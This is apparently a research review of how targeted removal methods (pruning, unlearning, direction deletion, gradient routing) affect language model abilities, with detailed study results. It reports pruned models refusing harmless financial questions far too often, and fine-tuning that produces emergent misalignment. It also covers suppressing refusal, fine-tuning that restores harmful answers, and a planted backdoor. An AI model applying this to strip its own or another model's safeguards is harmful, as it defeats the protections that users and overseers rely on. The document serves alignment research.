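| Model | Toxicity of its writing (0 to 1) | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
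|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Fine-tuning clearly did best when judged on ordinary text alone, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. Cutting connections avoided this damage but left more than half of the toxicity, so the table doesn't show which method would do less harm at the same level of toxicity.

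Guessing can also make a curve look flatter than it is. The Llama model that lost two layers fell from 32% to about 24% accuracy on MMLU, where guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. It kept 76% of its original score, which sounds like moderate damage even though the model was doing no better than guessing.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used brain injuries to test whether two abilities are independent. If an injury harms one ability and spares another, they call the result a single dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use a damaged knee to show why this is weak evidence of independence. The patient may walk normally but be unable to run. Both abilities depend on the knee, but running demands more of it.

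A double dissociation requires a second injury with the opposite effect. In the classic case, patients with brain damage in Broca's area have trouble producing speech but can understand it, while patients with damage in Wernicke's area speak fluently but have trouble understanding. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks cannot explain both patterns. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955.

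Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate machinery. Malharin and colleagues trained ten small networks to connect 80 written words to their meanings, made ten copies of each, and deleted random connections from the copies. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually did more harm to abstract words, but at every level of damage some copies lost more concrete words. Someone who compared one copy that lost more abstract words with one that lost more concrete words might conclude that the network had a separate system for each, even though the same set of connections was damaged in both. The cognitive scientist Chater argues that double dissociation therefore cannot be a general method for discovering modules.

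To predict collateral damage, a developer only needs to know whether some removal reliably eliminates one ability and spares the other. This is easier to establish in a language model than in a patient with brain damage, because researchers can choose what to damage, repeat the damage on identical copies, and compare the results with those of random deletions.

### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

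Users can often get around a model's refusal training with techniques called jailbreaks. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked whether they could remove the ability to write the harmful answer itself. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on those answers to estimate how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2, for example, the product is −1, so deleting the weight should raise the loss by about 1. They ranked the weights by this score, excluded any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the highest-ranked of the rest to zero.

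Researchers pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters in three models, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. They scored harmfulness from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1. In one test, they wrote the opening words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score on this test from 0.55 to 0.04. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and its average score on reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%.

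As a control, the researchers pruned random weights of similar size from the same parts of each model. This had almost no effect on harmfulness or anything else, so the result depended on which weights they chose.

The largest losses were in instruction following, where the pruned models tended to refuse too often. This over-refusal was severe on harmless subjects close to those the models had learned to refuse. The Llama model refused 2.3% of ordinary questions about financial advice before pruning and 70.1% afterward. The two Qwen models still answered most of these questions but often apologized first.

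More frequent refusal does not explain the whole effect. Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights behind refusal and again supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The best settings still cut the Llama model's harmfulness by 82% on requests from the collection used to choose which weights to prune, while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points. On a separate collection, harmfulness fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. Different pruning settings may account for some of this gap, but the removal probably worked less well on unfamiliar requests.

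Pruning the weights for harmful answers left the models able to refuse, and pruning the weights for refusal left them able to write harmful answers. The random variation that Malharin and colleagues found is unlikely to explain this double dissociation, because the pruning was targeted and the pattern appeared in more than one model.

The models still had the underlying knowledge, however. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right format but little usable content.

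### Abilities that did not separate

Orgad and colleagues used the same method to try to remove factual knowledge, choosing weights that helped the models answer 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Removing harmful answers had mostly spared factual knowledge, so this is a single dissociation, meaning that only one of the two removals left the other behavior mostly intact.

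The researchers suggest that factual recall shares weights with basic language processing. It may instead be that a harmful answer needs facts to be useful, and the scoring system gives higher scores to specific information. Geneticists would call this dependence vertical pleiotropy, and a more precise removal method could not prevent it. Plotting factual accuracy against an ability that needs few facts, such as arithmetic, would help distinguish these explanations.

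Removing the ability to detect harm had different effects in different models. The researchers asked each model whether a request was harmful, then pruned the weights that helped it answer. In the Llama model, harm detection, trivia accuracy and writing coherence declined together and eventually collapsed. The researchers found no setting that removed detection alone.

Orgad and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's ability to detect harmful requests until it called almost all of them harmless. They describe its other capabilities as largely intact, and its trivia accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But its average on the reasoning and language tests fell from 66% to 51%, so this removal, too, damaged other capabilities. They had used trivia accuracy to choose how much to prune, which would not have revealed this loss.

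A successful trial shows that the behavior can be removed without damaging the other abilities tested. A failed trial is weaker evidence, because a different method might still remove the behavior cleanly.

### Training stage and model size

Orgad and colleagues also pruned six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. The table shows how far they could reduce harmfulness while losing no more than 5 or 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy. They did not remove refusal from the three earliest checkpoints.

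| Training stage | Refusal left in place, 5 points | Refusal removed, 5 points | Refusal removed, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.1% | – | – |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | – | – |
| Long texts | 70.4% | – | – |
| Example answers (SFT) | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Preferred answers (DPO) | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

Separability rose at every stage when refusal was in place. Once refusal was removed, the SFT model lost most of its apparent separability, while the DPO model kept nearly all of its own. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. In the last two rows, the DPO model looks more separable than the final model with a limit of five points but slightly less separable with a limit of ten, so comparing models at a single limit can mislead.

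Orgad and colleagues think that safety training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers into fewer weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct fits this account because it learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and with refusal removed, they could cut its harmfulness by only 12.2% within the five-point limit. But the OLMo checkpoints differ in more than their safety training, and the researchers say confirming the cause would require a controlled experiment.

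Separability also increased with size in the Qwen2.5 family. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no separation, the 7-billion model showed separation with significant side effects, and the 14- and 32-billion models gave the best results. The models could still refuse here, so some of the improvement could come from larger models refusing more readily after pruning.

Across models, larger reductions in harmfulness tended to accompany larger increases in refusal, with a correlation of 0.66, but the increase in refusal appears only after pruning.

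### Weight overlap as a predictor

If two abilities depend on different weights, removing one seems likely to spare the other. Researchers often measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights both abilities use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. If one ability uses weights 1 to 5 and another uses weights 5 to 9, they share one weight out of nine, so the index is 1/9, or about 0.11. The index is 0 when they share no weights and 1 when they use exactly the same ones.

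Orgad and colleagues compared the sets of weights they had identified for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm. Every pair of sets had an overlap index below 0.033, which means that two sets of equal size would share less than 6.4% of their weights.

Pruning the set of weights for one ability could still damage another. When the researchers pruned the weights for explaining harm from the Llama model, the quality of its explanations fell from 4.6 to 1.2 out of 5, its recognition of harmful requests fell from 99% to 17%, and the coherence of its harmful answers fell from 0.72 to 0.23. Its trivia accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the original model is approximate, because the researchers supplied the opening words of the original model's responses but not the pruned model's. Pruning the weights for refusal also made explanations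 worse.

One likely reason is that the index counts only the top-ranked weights. Suppose four weights have these invented importance scores:

| Weight | Importance for explaining harm | Importance for detecting harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 9 |

The top two weights are A and B for explaining and C and D for detecting, so the two sets have a Jaccard index of zero. But A and B also account for 15 of the 34 points of importance for detecting, so pruning them could greatly damage that ability.

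Adding up how important the pruned weights were to the *other* ability would have given a warning of the damage. That sum is a causal predictor, but it could fail, like other forecasts that extrapolate from small changes.

A low index is also less reassuring when the sets are tiny. Two random sets of 80,000 weights from a model with eight billion would share fewer than one weight on average, while two sets of that size with an index of 0.03 would share about 4,700. The index can also be low because the sets differ in size. Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of removing refusal, one of which pruned about 2,600 times as many weights as the other, and reported an overlap of 0.02%. If that figure is a Jaccard index, its highest possible value was about 0.04%, which it would have reached if the larger set had contained all of the smaller one.

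High overlap can also be misleading. A circuit is a set of components that can largely perform a task without the rest of the model. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied circuits for simple operations on text. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting items overlapped more than most, with indexes of 0.36 to 0.42, but they did worse than other circuits on tasks they were not made for. The experiment tested whether shared parts are enough to perform a task, so it doesn't show what breaks when a researcher removes them.

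The measured overlap between circuits depends heavily on which parts are counted. In Gemma 2 models, Li and Subramani found overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between circuits made of whole components. The circuits for Boolean logic and for identifying the recipient in a sentence were identical. With another way of finding circuits, the average overlap fell from about 0.38 to nearly zero as the selection rule became stricter. A count of shared parts therefore has the same weakness as a geneticist's count of affected traits, since both can change greatly with the threshold.

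Overlap did match the effects of pruning in one of Orgad and colleagues' comparisons. The weights for different kinds of harmful answer overlapped substantially, and pruning the weights for one kind reduced the others. These weights had almost no overlap with those for trivia, and pruning them left the model's ability to answer trivia questions mostly intact. Overlap may help identify behaviors that will disappear together, but low overlap is not good evidence that pruning will leave an ability undamaged.

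### Hazardous knowledge and toxic language

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared removing knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks with removing toxic language, using four models with seven to eight billion parameters. For the hazardous knowledge, they modified RMU, the method that scrambles activations. The same approach reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

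A method designed to reduce toxicity lowered it by 6–24%. The researchers found a toxicity direction in each of nine layers, then trained the model to make its activations on toxic text orthogonal to those directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions in different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, so removing a single direction throughout the model would have missed much of the toxicity signal.

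Atil and colleagues adjusted for guessing, then multiplied the amount of unlearning by the general knowledge retained to get one score. An unmodified model scores above zero because it already gets some hazardous questions wrong and writes some text that isn't toxic.

| Model | Hazardous knowledge, before → after | Toxic language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.43 |
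| Mistral 7B | 0.28 → 0.43 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.35 |

The Llama model had the best result for removing toxic language and the worst for removing hazardous knowledge. Its score of zero on the latter implies that its general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing. A successful trial with toxic language would have been a poor guide to removing hazardous knowledge. The two removals also used different methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from how the model stores each behavior.

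The score also describes only one point on a trade-off curve. A removal that gets 0.9 for unlearning and 0.5 for retained knowledge scores 0.45, as does one that gets 0.5 and 0.9, though a developer would probably care a great deal about the difference.

### When a trial result carries over

If a developer runs the planned removal on an exact copy of the model, the trial directly shows how the removal affects the abilities tested. The result is a prediction only when the real removal will differ from the trial, or when the developer wants to know about untested abilities.

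Orgad and colleagues found that pruning weights chosen from examples of malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts behaving badly on other subjects. In most cases, pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another. The side effects were less consistent, and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, pruning based on bad advice about extreme sports significantly reduced coding ability.

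Applying a trial's result to a later checkpoint is riskier. A trial on the SFT version of OLMo 3 would have suggested that harmful answers were hard to separate from factual knowledge, but one more stage of training changed that. Similarly, the effects of deleting a gene depend on the yeast strain. Training after a removal can also weaken its effect. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on ordinary instructions, the pruned Llama model was still 88% less harmful than the unpruned one, but the difference was only 32% for the largest Qwen model.

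Some evidence on whether trial results transfer between models comes from *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026), which removed common-sense reasoning from six models by training each to rate right and wrong answers as equally likely. In each model, the average score on a broad set of 24 abilities changed by no more than three points. But accuracy on common-sense reasoning fell by 38 points in one model and only 10 in another, so the trials do not show how much a deep removal would damage other abilities in every model.

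The results also depended on the rank of the update. In a small Llama model, the simplest version (rank 1) lowered moral reasoning by 44 points and the ability to identify who received something by 28. A slightly more flexible version (rank 2) lowered moral reasoning by 28 points and recipient identification by 43. Chance may explain part of this reversal, because each test had only about 20 to 40 questions. Still, which abilities are easiest to remove may differ even between variants of the same method.

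Dhoka and colleagues deleted layers from four small models and compared the order in which six abilities broke. Agreement between the orders was 0.92 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. It fell to 0.62 after they corrected for guessing. Tool use and math were among the most damaged abilities in every model, but the order of the rest varied.

They also tested whether short trials could guide the training that repairs a pruned model. The trials were better at choosing between options than at predicting the results of a much longer run. In all four models, one short run per option correctly identified which parameters to train. Using 21 short runs to plan the mix of training data worked less well. Math recovered too slowly for the short runs to show how much it would gain from longer training, and an equal mix of data did at least as well as the planned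 mix for the same total amount of training.

An order of damage that is consistent for one kind of removal may not hold for another. Deleting two layers from the Llama model cut its instruction-following score to 43% of the original. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) instead narrowed the MLP layers of a Llama 3.2 model of about the same size, and the score rose to as much as 175% of the original.

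## What removing safety training costs a model

Safety training is further training that makes a language model less likely to cause harm, and its most visible result is refusal. If suppressing refusal always made a model less capable, attackers would have to settle for a weaker model. Two recent studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether suppressing refusal reduces capability.

### Two sets of test scores

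Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked whether a model can tell that someone else supplied the opening words of one of its earlier answers. To find out whether this ability depends on refusal, they suppressed refusal in six open models by deleting a single direction, and deleted random directions as a control. They then tested whether the models still worked normally, using 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The table shows each model's original score, in percent, and how many points it gained or lost.

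| Model | Original score | Change with refusal suppressed | Change with a random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, whose score fell by 2.1 points, or 2.8% of its original value. Deleting a random direction did not cause a similar fall in that model. Four of the other five scores rose slightly, and the average score across all six models fell by 0.1 points.

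*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models took three difficult tests before and after refusal was suppressed: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (demanding reasoning tasks). Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, typically by 5–30% of the original score.

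Suppressing refusal also left more answers to harmful requests unfinished. The share rose from 0.3–2.4% to 2.4–4.1% with the version of the intervention that Yamaguchi and colleagues used in the capability tests. Another version left 39.9% of the answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, unfinished, and some of that model's reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The same version slightly reduced the number of unfinished answers in two of the other models.

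### Why the scores disagree

The difficulty of the tests could explain much of the disagreement. In the MMLU test, models could write at most four tokens and were scored only on the letter of their answer. An AIME problem can take many steps, which gives small errors more chances to change the answer. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If any error makes the final answer wrong, the model solves about 37% of problems. If suppressing refusal lowers its accuracy to 98.8% per step, it solves about 30%, a relative loss of 18%. On a one-step test, the same change would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Real models notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual effect is probably less extreme.

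Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points when Nguyen and colleagues suppressed refusal. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, scores fell in all but two of the twelve results, so Qwen3-8B's must have fallen on at least one of the three tests. However, Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning on those tests, while the four-token limit on MMLU left no room for reasoning.

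The interventions also differed. Both teams deleted a direction, but Nguyen and colleagues put more weight on leaving the model's ordinary outputs unchanged when they chose theirs. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead suppressed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by removing selected attention heads and neurons. MMLU scores fell from 69.7% to 64.2% in the Llama model and from 77.1% to 74.9% in the Qwen model. The standard errors were 0.4 points or less, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the same two models had gained 0.5 and 0.7 points on MMLU. Depending on the method, suppressing refusal can therefore lower scores even on a test that requires no long reasoning.

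Noise probably accounts for some of the losses on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave this test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eight times. Its average score was 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, and fell to 7.5% after further training. This is a relative loss of 28%, but only about one standard error.

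Noise is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. If each of Yamaguchi and colleagues' twelve scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more would have fallen only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the results are independent, but they aren't, because each model took three of the tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues also report no capability results for deleting a random direction, so some of the loss could come from deleting any direction.

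The difficulty of the tests and the choice of intervention both seem to affect how much capability a model appears to lose, but no one has separated their effects. Researchers could separate them by giving the difficult reasoning tests to the same altered models that kept their MMLU scores, and to models with a random direction removed.

### A loss that MMLU missed

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found a loss that did not affect MMLU scores. They supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, let the model continue, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They asked the same question about answers the model had written entirely itself. A model that can tell the difference should say more often that it meant its own answers.

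Before the researchers suppressed refusal, Qwen3-14B labeled 83.9% of its own answers as intended, compared with 42.1% of the answers that the researchers had started for it. Afterward, the figures were 74.1% and 73.6%, so the model no longer distinguished between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference fell from 27.6 percentage points to almost exactly zero. Both models' MMLU scores rose slightly.

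Deleting a random direction sometimes did similar damage. It eliminated the difference in Qwen3-14B too, and reduced it to an average of 10.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The clearest evidence that refusal itself matters comes from Gemma-3-27B, where suppressing refusal reduced the difference from 13.1 points to 2.4, while deleting random directions raised it to an average of 17.6.

The models' explanations suggest why refusal might matter. When the models said an answer was not their own, the Llama models most often cited their policies, and the Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety protocols. If models identify these answers as not their own mostly because they would normally refuse to write them, then removing refusal also removes this ability, as in vertical pleiotropy, and a more precise removal would not prevent the loss.

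### Is safety a separate part of the model?

A model could lose refusal without losing other abilities if a separate set of components produced refusal. Yu and colleagues used an optimizer to look for a small circuit that produces refusals of harmful requests and a large remainder that preserves the model's other abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons eliminated nearly all refusals. They conclude that safety relies on sparse circuits that are structurally distinct from those for general ability.

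Removing the circuit, which contains less than 1% of the model's neurons, lowered its MMLU score from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the circuit is not fully separate from the model's general capabilities. Yu and colleagues say the remaining model preserved 92.1% of those capabilities, which is the second score divided by the first. When they removed only whole attention heads, MMLU fell by 10.4 points, even though this eliminated fewer refusals. Their search also penalized overlap between the circuit and the rest of the model, so the low overlap they found is partly a result of how they searched.

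Yu and colleagues also tested whether a small circuit could refuse without the rest of the model. In the Llama model, a circuit with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons gave no harmful answers. But a circuit that produced only nonsense would get the same result. In another experiment, the researchers themselves attribute a perfect safety score to the model's collapse.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for separation in the changes that alignment training had made to the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Alignment training teaches a model to be helpful and honest as well as harmless. They treated the directions with the largest changes, and all combinations of those directions, as a candidate "safety subspace".

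They then trained the aligned models further, either on math problems or on harmful answers. The changes from harmful training fell within the subspace no more than the changes from math training did, which is evidence that the subspace isn't specific to safety. Keeping only the changes inside the subspace preserved more of both the math gain and the harmfulness than keeping only changes in random directions did. Any change within the subspace seems to have a large effect on the model's behavior.

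Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of four-fifths math and one-fifth harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harmful part. Training raised the math accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters from 61% to 73%, and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. With half of the directions filtered out, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69. Filtering therefore removed two-thirds of the gain in math and a little over half of the added harm.

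Finally, they looked for any other subspace specific to safety by comparing the most prominent directions in each set of changes. In the aligned models, the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from math training than with those from alignment training. They found no sign of a separate subspace in the activations either, since two collections of harmful prompts did not always produce more similar activations than one collection of harmful prompts and one of math problems.

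Both sets of measurements can be right because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues tested which parts a finished model needs in order to refuse. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly tested whether training on harmful and harmless material changes the weights in different directions. Suppose 100 neurons detect features of a request, and one later neuron combines their signals into a decision to refuse. Deleting the later neuron would stop refusals and leave the other 100 intact. But training on harmful material might weaken refusal by changing those 100 neurons, and training on math might change the same ones.

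Comparing the most prominent directions can also miss a single important one. Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap score averages over all the directions in the smaller subspace, so if there are 500, one of them can change the score by at most 0.002. A model could therefore have a refusal direction that researchers can delete with little effect on MMLU, even if they find no separate safety subspace using this score.

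The two papers' broader conclusions are harder to reconcile, but the evidence fits partial separation between safety and general ability better than full separation or full entanglement. Yu and colleagues call safety circuits "orthogonal" to those for general ability, but removing the Llama model's circuit lowered its MMLU score by 5.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues suppressed refusal with almost no loss on the same exam, although Ponkshe and colleagues call safety "highly entangled" with general learning. The loss appears to depend on the removal method and the ability tested.

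### A small conflict between reasoning and safety

In two Qwen2.5 models, with three and seven billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues measured the angle between a direction for refusing and one for reasoning correctly. Through much of each model, the cosine was negative, averaging about −0.13. This is an angle of about 97 degrees, so the directions point very slightly against each other. The overlap is small but larger than we would expect from two random directions in models of this size.

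However, an overlap of this size predicts little direct damage. If an activation contained only a reasoning signal, deleting the refusal direction would weaken that signal by 0.13², or about 1.7%. This estimate is rough because Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine after rescaling the activations, and the ordinary cosine could differ.

The cosine also can't show whether deleting refusal would help or hurt reasoning, because that depends on whether the deleted signal is positive or negative. If a model is about to refuse and its refusal reading is 10, deletion raises the reasoning reading by 1.3 (−10 × −0.13). If the model is about to answer a math problem, its refusal reading might be −10, and deletion would then lower the reasoning reading by 1.3.

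Zhu and colleagues' training experiments show a larger conflict in the opposite direction, in which improving reasoning can weaken safety. After they trained both models on harmless reasoning examples, the smaller model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger one fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. These results don't show that removing safety would change reasoning. The same training did not produce this pattern in a Gemma model, a Ministral model or a larger Qwen2.5 model.

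Movement along the safety direction did not fully explain the result even in the two models where safety got worse. In the larger model, training consistently moved activations away from safe behavior in the part of the model most relevant to refusal. In the smaller model, activations moved both toward and away from safe behavior, with an average movement near zero, but harmful answers increased almost as much.

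### Free to add, free to remove

If developers can add safety to a model without reducing its other abilities, perhaps anyone can remove it without reducing them either. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety training can leave a model's other abilities unchanged.
2. Removing the safety behavior means undoing the changes that safety training made.
3. Undoing those changes returns the other abilities to their level before safety training, which by the first premise is their present level.
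4. So removing the safety behavior costs nothing.

A method by Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, is a good test of this argument because they designed it to make the first premise true. They ran general questions through a model and recorded the activations entering each weight matrix W. Let K be the matrix of those activations. Safety training adds a change Δ to the weights, and the method allows only changes for which ΔK = 0. The layer's output on the recorded activations is then

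(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

so it is the same as before. A change that satisfies this condition lies in the null space of K. AlphaEdit uses the same idea to protect existing facts. If someone later subtracts Δ, the output on these activations is still WK, so removing the safety training is as harmless as adding it.

Niu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward safe answers and removed the disallowed part of each training step. The table shows some of their results, in percent. The last two rows show the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

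| Test | Llama3-8B-Instruct, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 → 63.6 | 71.7 → 71.7 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 → 93.2 | 94.4 → 94.3 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 75.4 → 76.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 7.5 → 0.2 | 13.8 → 0.5 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 34.2 → 16.8 | 41.9 → 19.5 |

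Both models became much safer, and most of their other scores hardly changed. The largest drop across seven tests of general ability was 2.9 points, for the Llama model on following instructions, although the paper's text gives it as 2.67%. On the hardest mathematics test, the Llama model's score fell from 5.7% to 5.0%, a relative loss of 12%, but the Qwen model's score rose.

These results support the first premise only approximately. K came from 1,000 sampled examples of common-sense, math and coding questions, and the method ignores directions that those examples hardly use. When Niu and colleagues used more examples, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, because preserving ability and improving safety still required some of the same directions.

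A safety behavior can also do harm that capability tests don't measure. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to recognize answers that someone else had started. Two of their three training methods changed MMLU scores by no more than one point. But most of the models became more likely to continue a harmful answer when someone supplied its opening. With one of these methods, Gemma-3-27B's rate rose from 39.6% to 68.2%.

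The second premise is weaker than the first. A developer who has the model from before safety training can undo the changes exactly by going back to it. Someone who has only the finished model doesn't know Δ and has to find another change that removes the behavior, and the null-space guarantee doesn't cover the effects of that change.

Suppose general tasks all produce the activation (1, 0), while harmful requests produce (0.6, 0.8). Safety training adds 5 to the weight on the second coordinate. This raises the layer's output on harmful requests by 4, which triggers a refusal, and does not change the output on general tasks. Subtracting 5 from the same weight would remove the refusal without changing the output on general tasks. Subtracting 2.4 from the first weight and 3.2 from the second would also lower the output on harmful requests by 4, but it would lower the output on general tasks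 by 2.4.

Removing a behavior can lower a model's benchmark score even if adding it did not. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The backdoor made the model misclassify news articles rewritten in a poetic style. This training left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 69.7%. When the researchers removed the components they had identified as responsible, the score fell to 66.4%, and the backdoor still worked 15% of the time. Reversing the original training would have restored the first model exactly, so the drop came from their removal method.

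The argument also assumes that later training doesn't build on the safety behavior. But suppose safety training creates a signal that marks risky medical questions, and later training teaches the model to check drug doses more carefully whenever that signal is present. Removing the signal would then make the model's medical answers worse, even if adding it had changed nothing else.

The equation shows how this could happen. Later training can change the activations that reach a layer from K to K′, so ΔK′ may no longer be zero. Subtracting Δ would then change the layer's output by −ΔK′. Niu and colleagues did not remove the safety behavior, so their results don't show whether later training creates this dependence by accident. Developers could also create it on purpose by training models to fail when someone tampers with them.

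Another objection is that refusal is only one part of safety training. Niu and colleagues also started with models that already refused most harmful requests, so undoing their changes would leave a model that still refused most such requests. The results support the claim that these models can be made safer with little loss of capability, but they don't measure how the original safety training, or removing it, affects capabilities.

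Suppressing refusal can also leave other effects of safety training in place. After Zhu and colleagues' reasoning training, a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from either model's activations with 98% accuracy. But classifiers could no longer predict whether the model would refuse with better accuracy than always guessing the more common outcome. The models still represented harmfulness even though they no longer reliably acted on it. A small loss on MMLU after suppressing refusal therefore doesn't show how much capability a model would lose if someone removed everything it learned from safety training.

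## Training a model so that removal is clean or costly

How much damage a removal does depends partly on how developers trained the model. If they expect to remove some knowledge later, they can train the model to keep it in a few weights that are easy to delete. If they don't want anyone to remove a safety behavior, they can train the model so that its other abilities depend on that behavior. The "free to add, free to remove" argument would then fail, because the developers would have created the dependence on purpose.

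### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer choose which weights each kind of example may change. Their procedure for removing knowledge has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the unwanted texts, block or weaken the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
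3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair any damage.

Suppose a biology passage produces a gradient of 2 for an original weight and 3 for a new one. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would lower the weights by 0.2 and 0.3. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradients by 0 and 1, so the original weight stays the same and the new one falls by 0.3. The model still uses both weights to process the passage.

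A simpler approach is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of the training data. But filters miss some passages, and the model learns from those. Cloud and colleagues compared filtering with gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. Filtering gave the most durable removal when every unwanted story had a label. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

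Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Suppose a model's output on biology text is the sum of a shared weight and a removable weight, both starting at 0, and the correct output is 10. A labeled passage trains only the removable weight, which rises to 10. When an unlabeled passage follows, the output is already correct, so the shared weight doesn't change. Deleting the removable weight returns the output to 0. Filtering would remove the labeled passage from the training data, and the unlabeled one would raise the shared weight to 10.

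They also tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and briefly on two hazardous texts, to see whether the knowledge would return. The deletion became selective only after this retraining, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

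### What clean removal costs

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025), which involved Anthropic researchers, introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer. Text labeled as biology can update only these parts. The model processes some of the other text with the reserved parts switched off, so it learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model.

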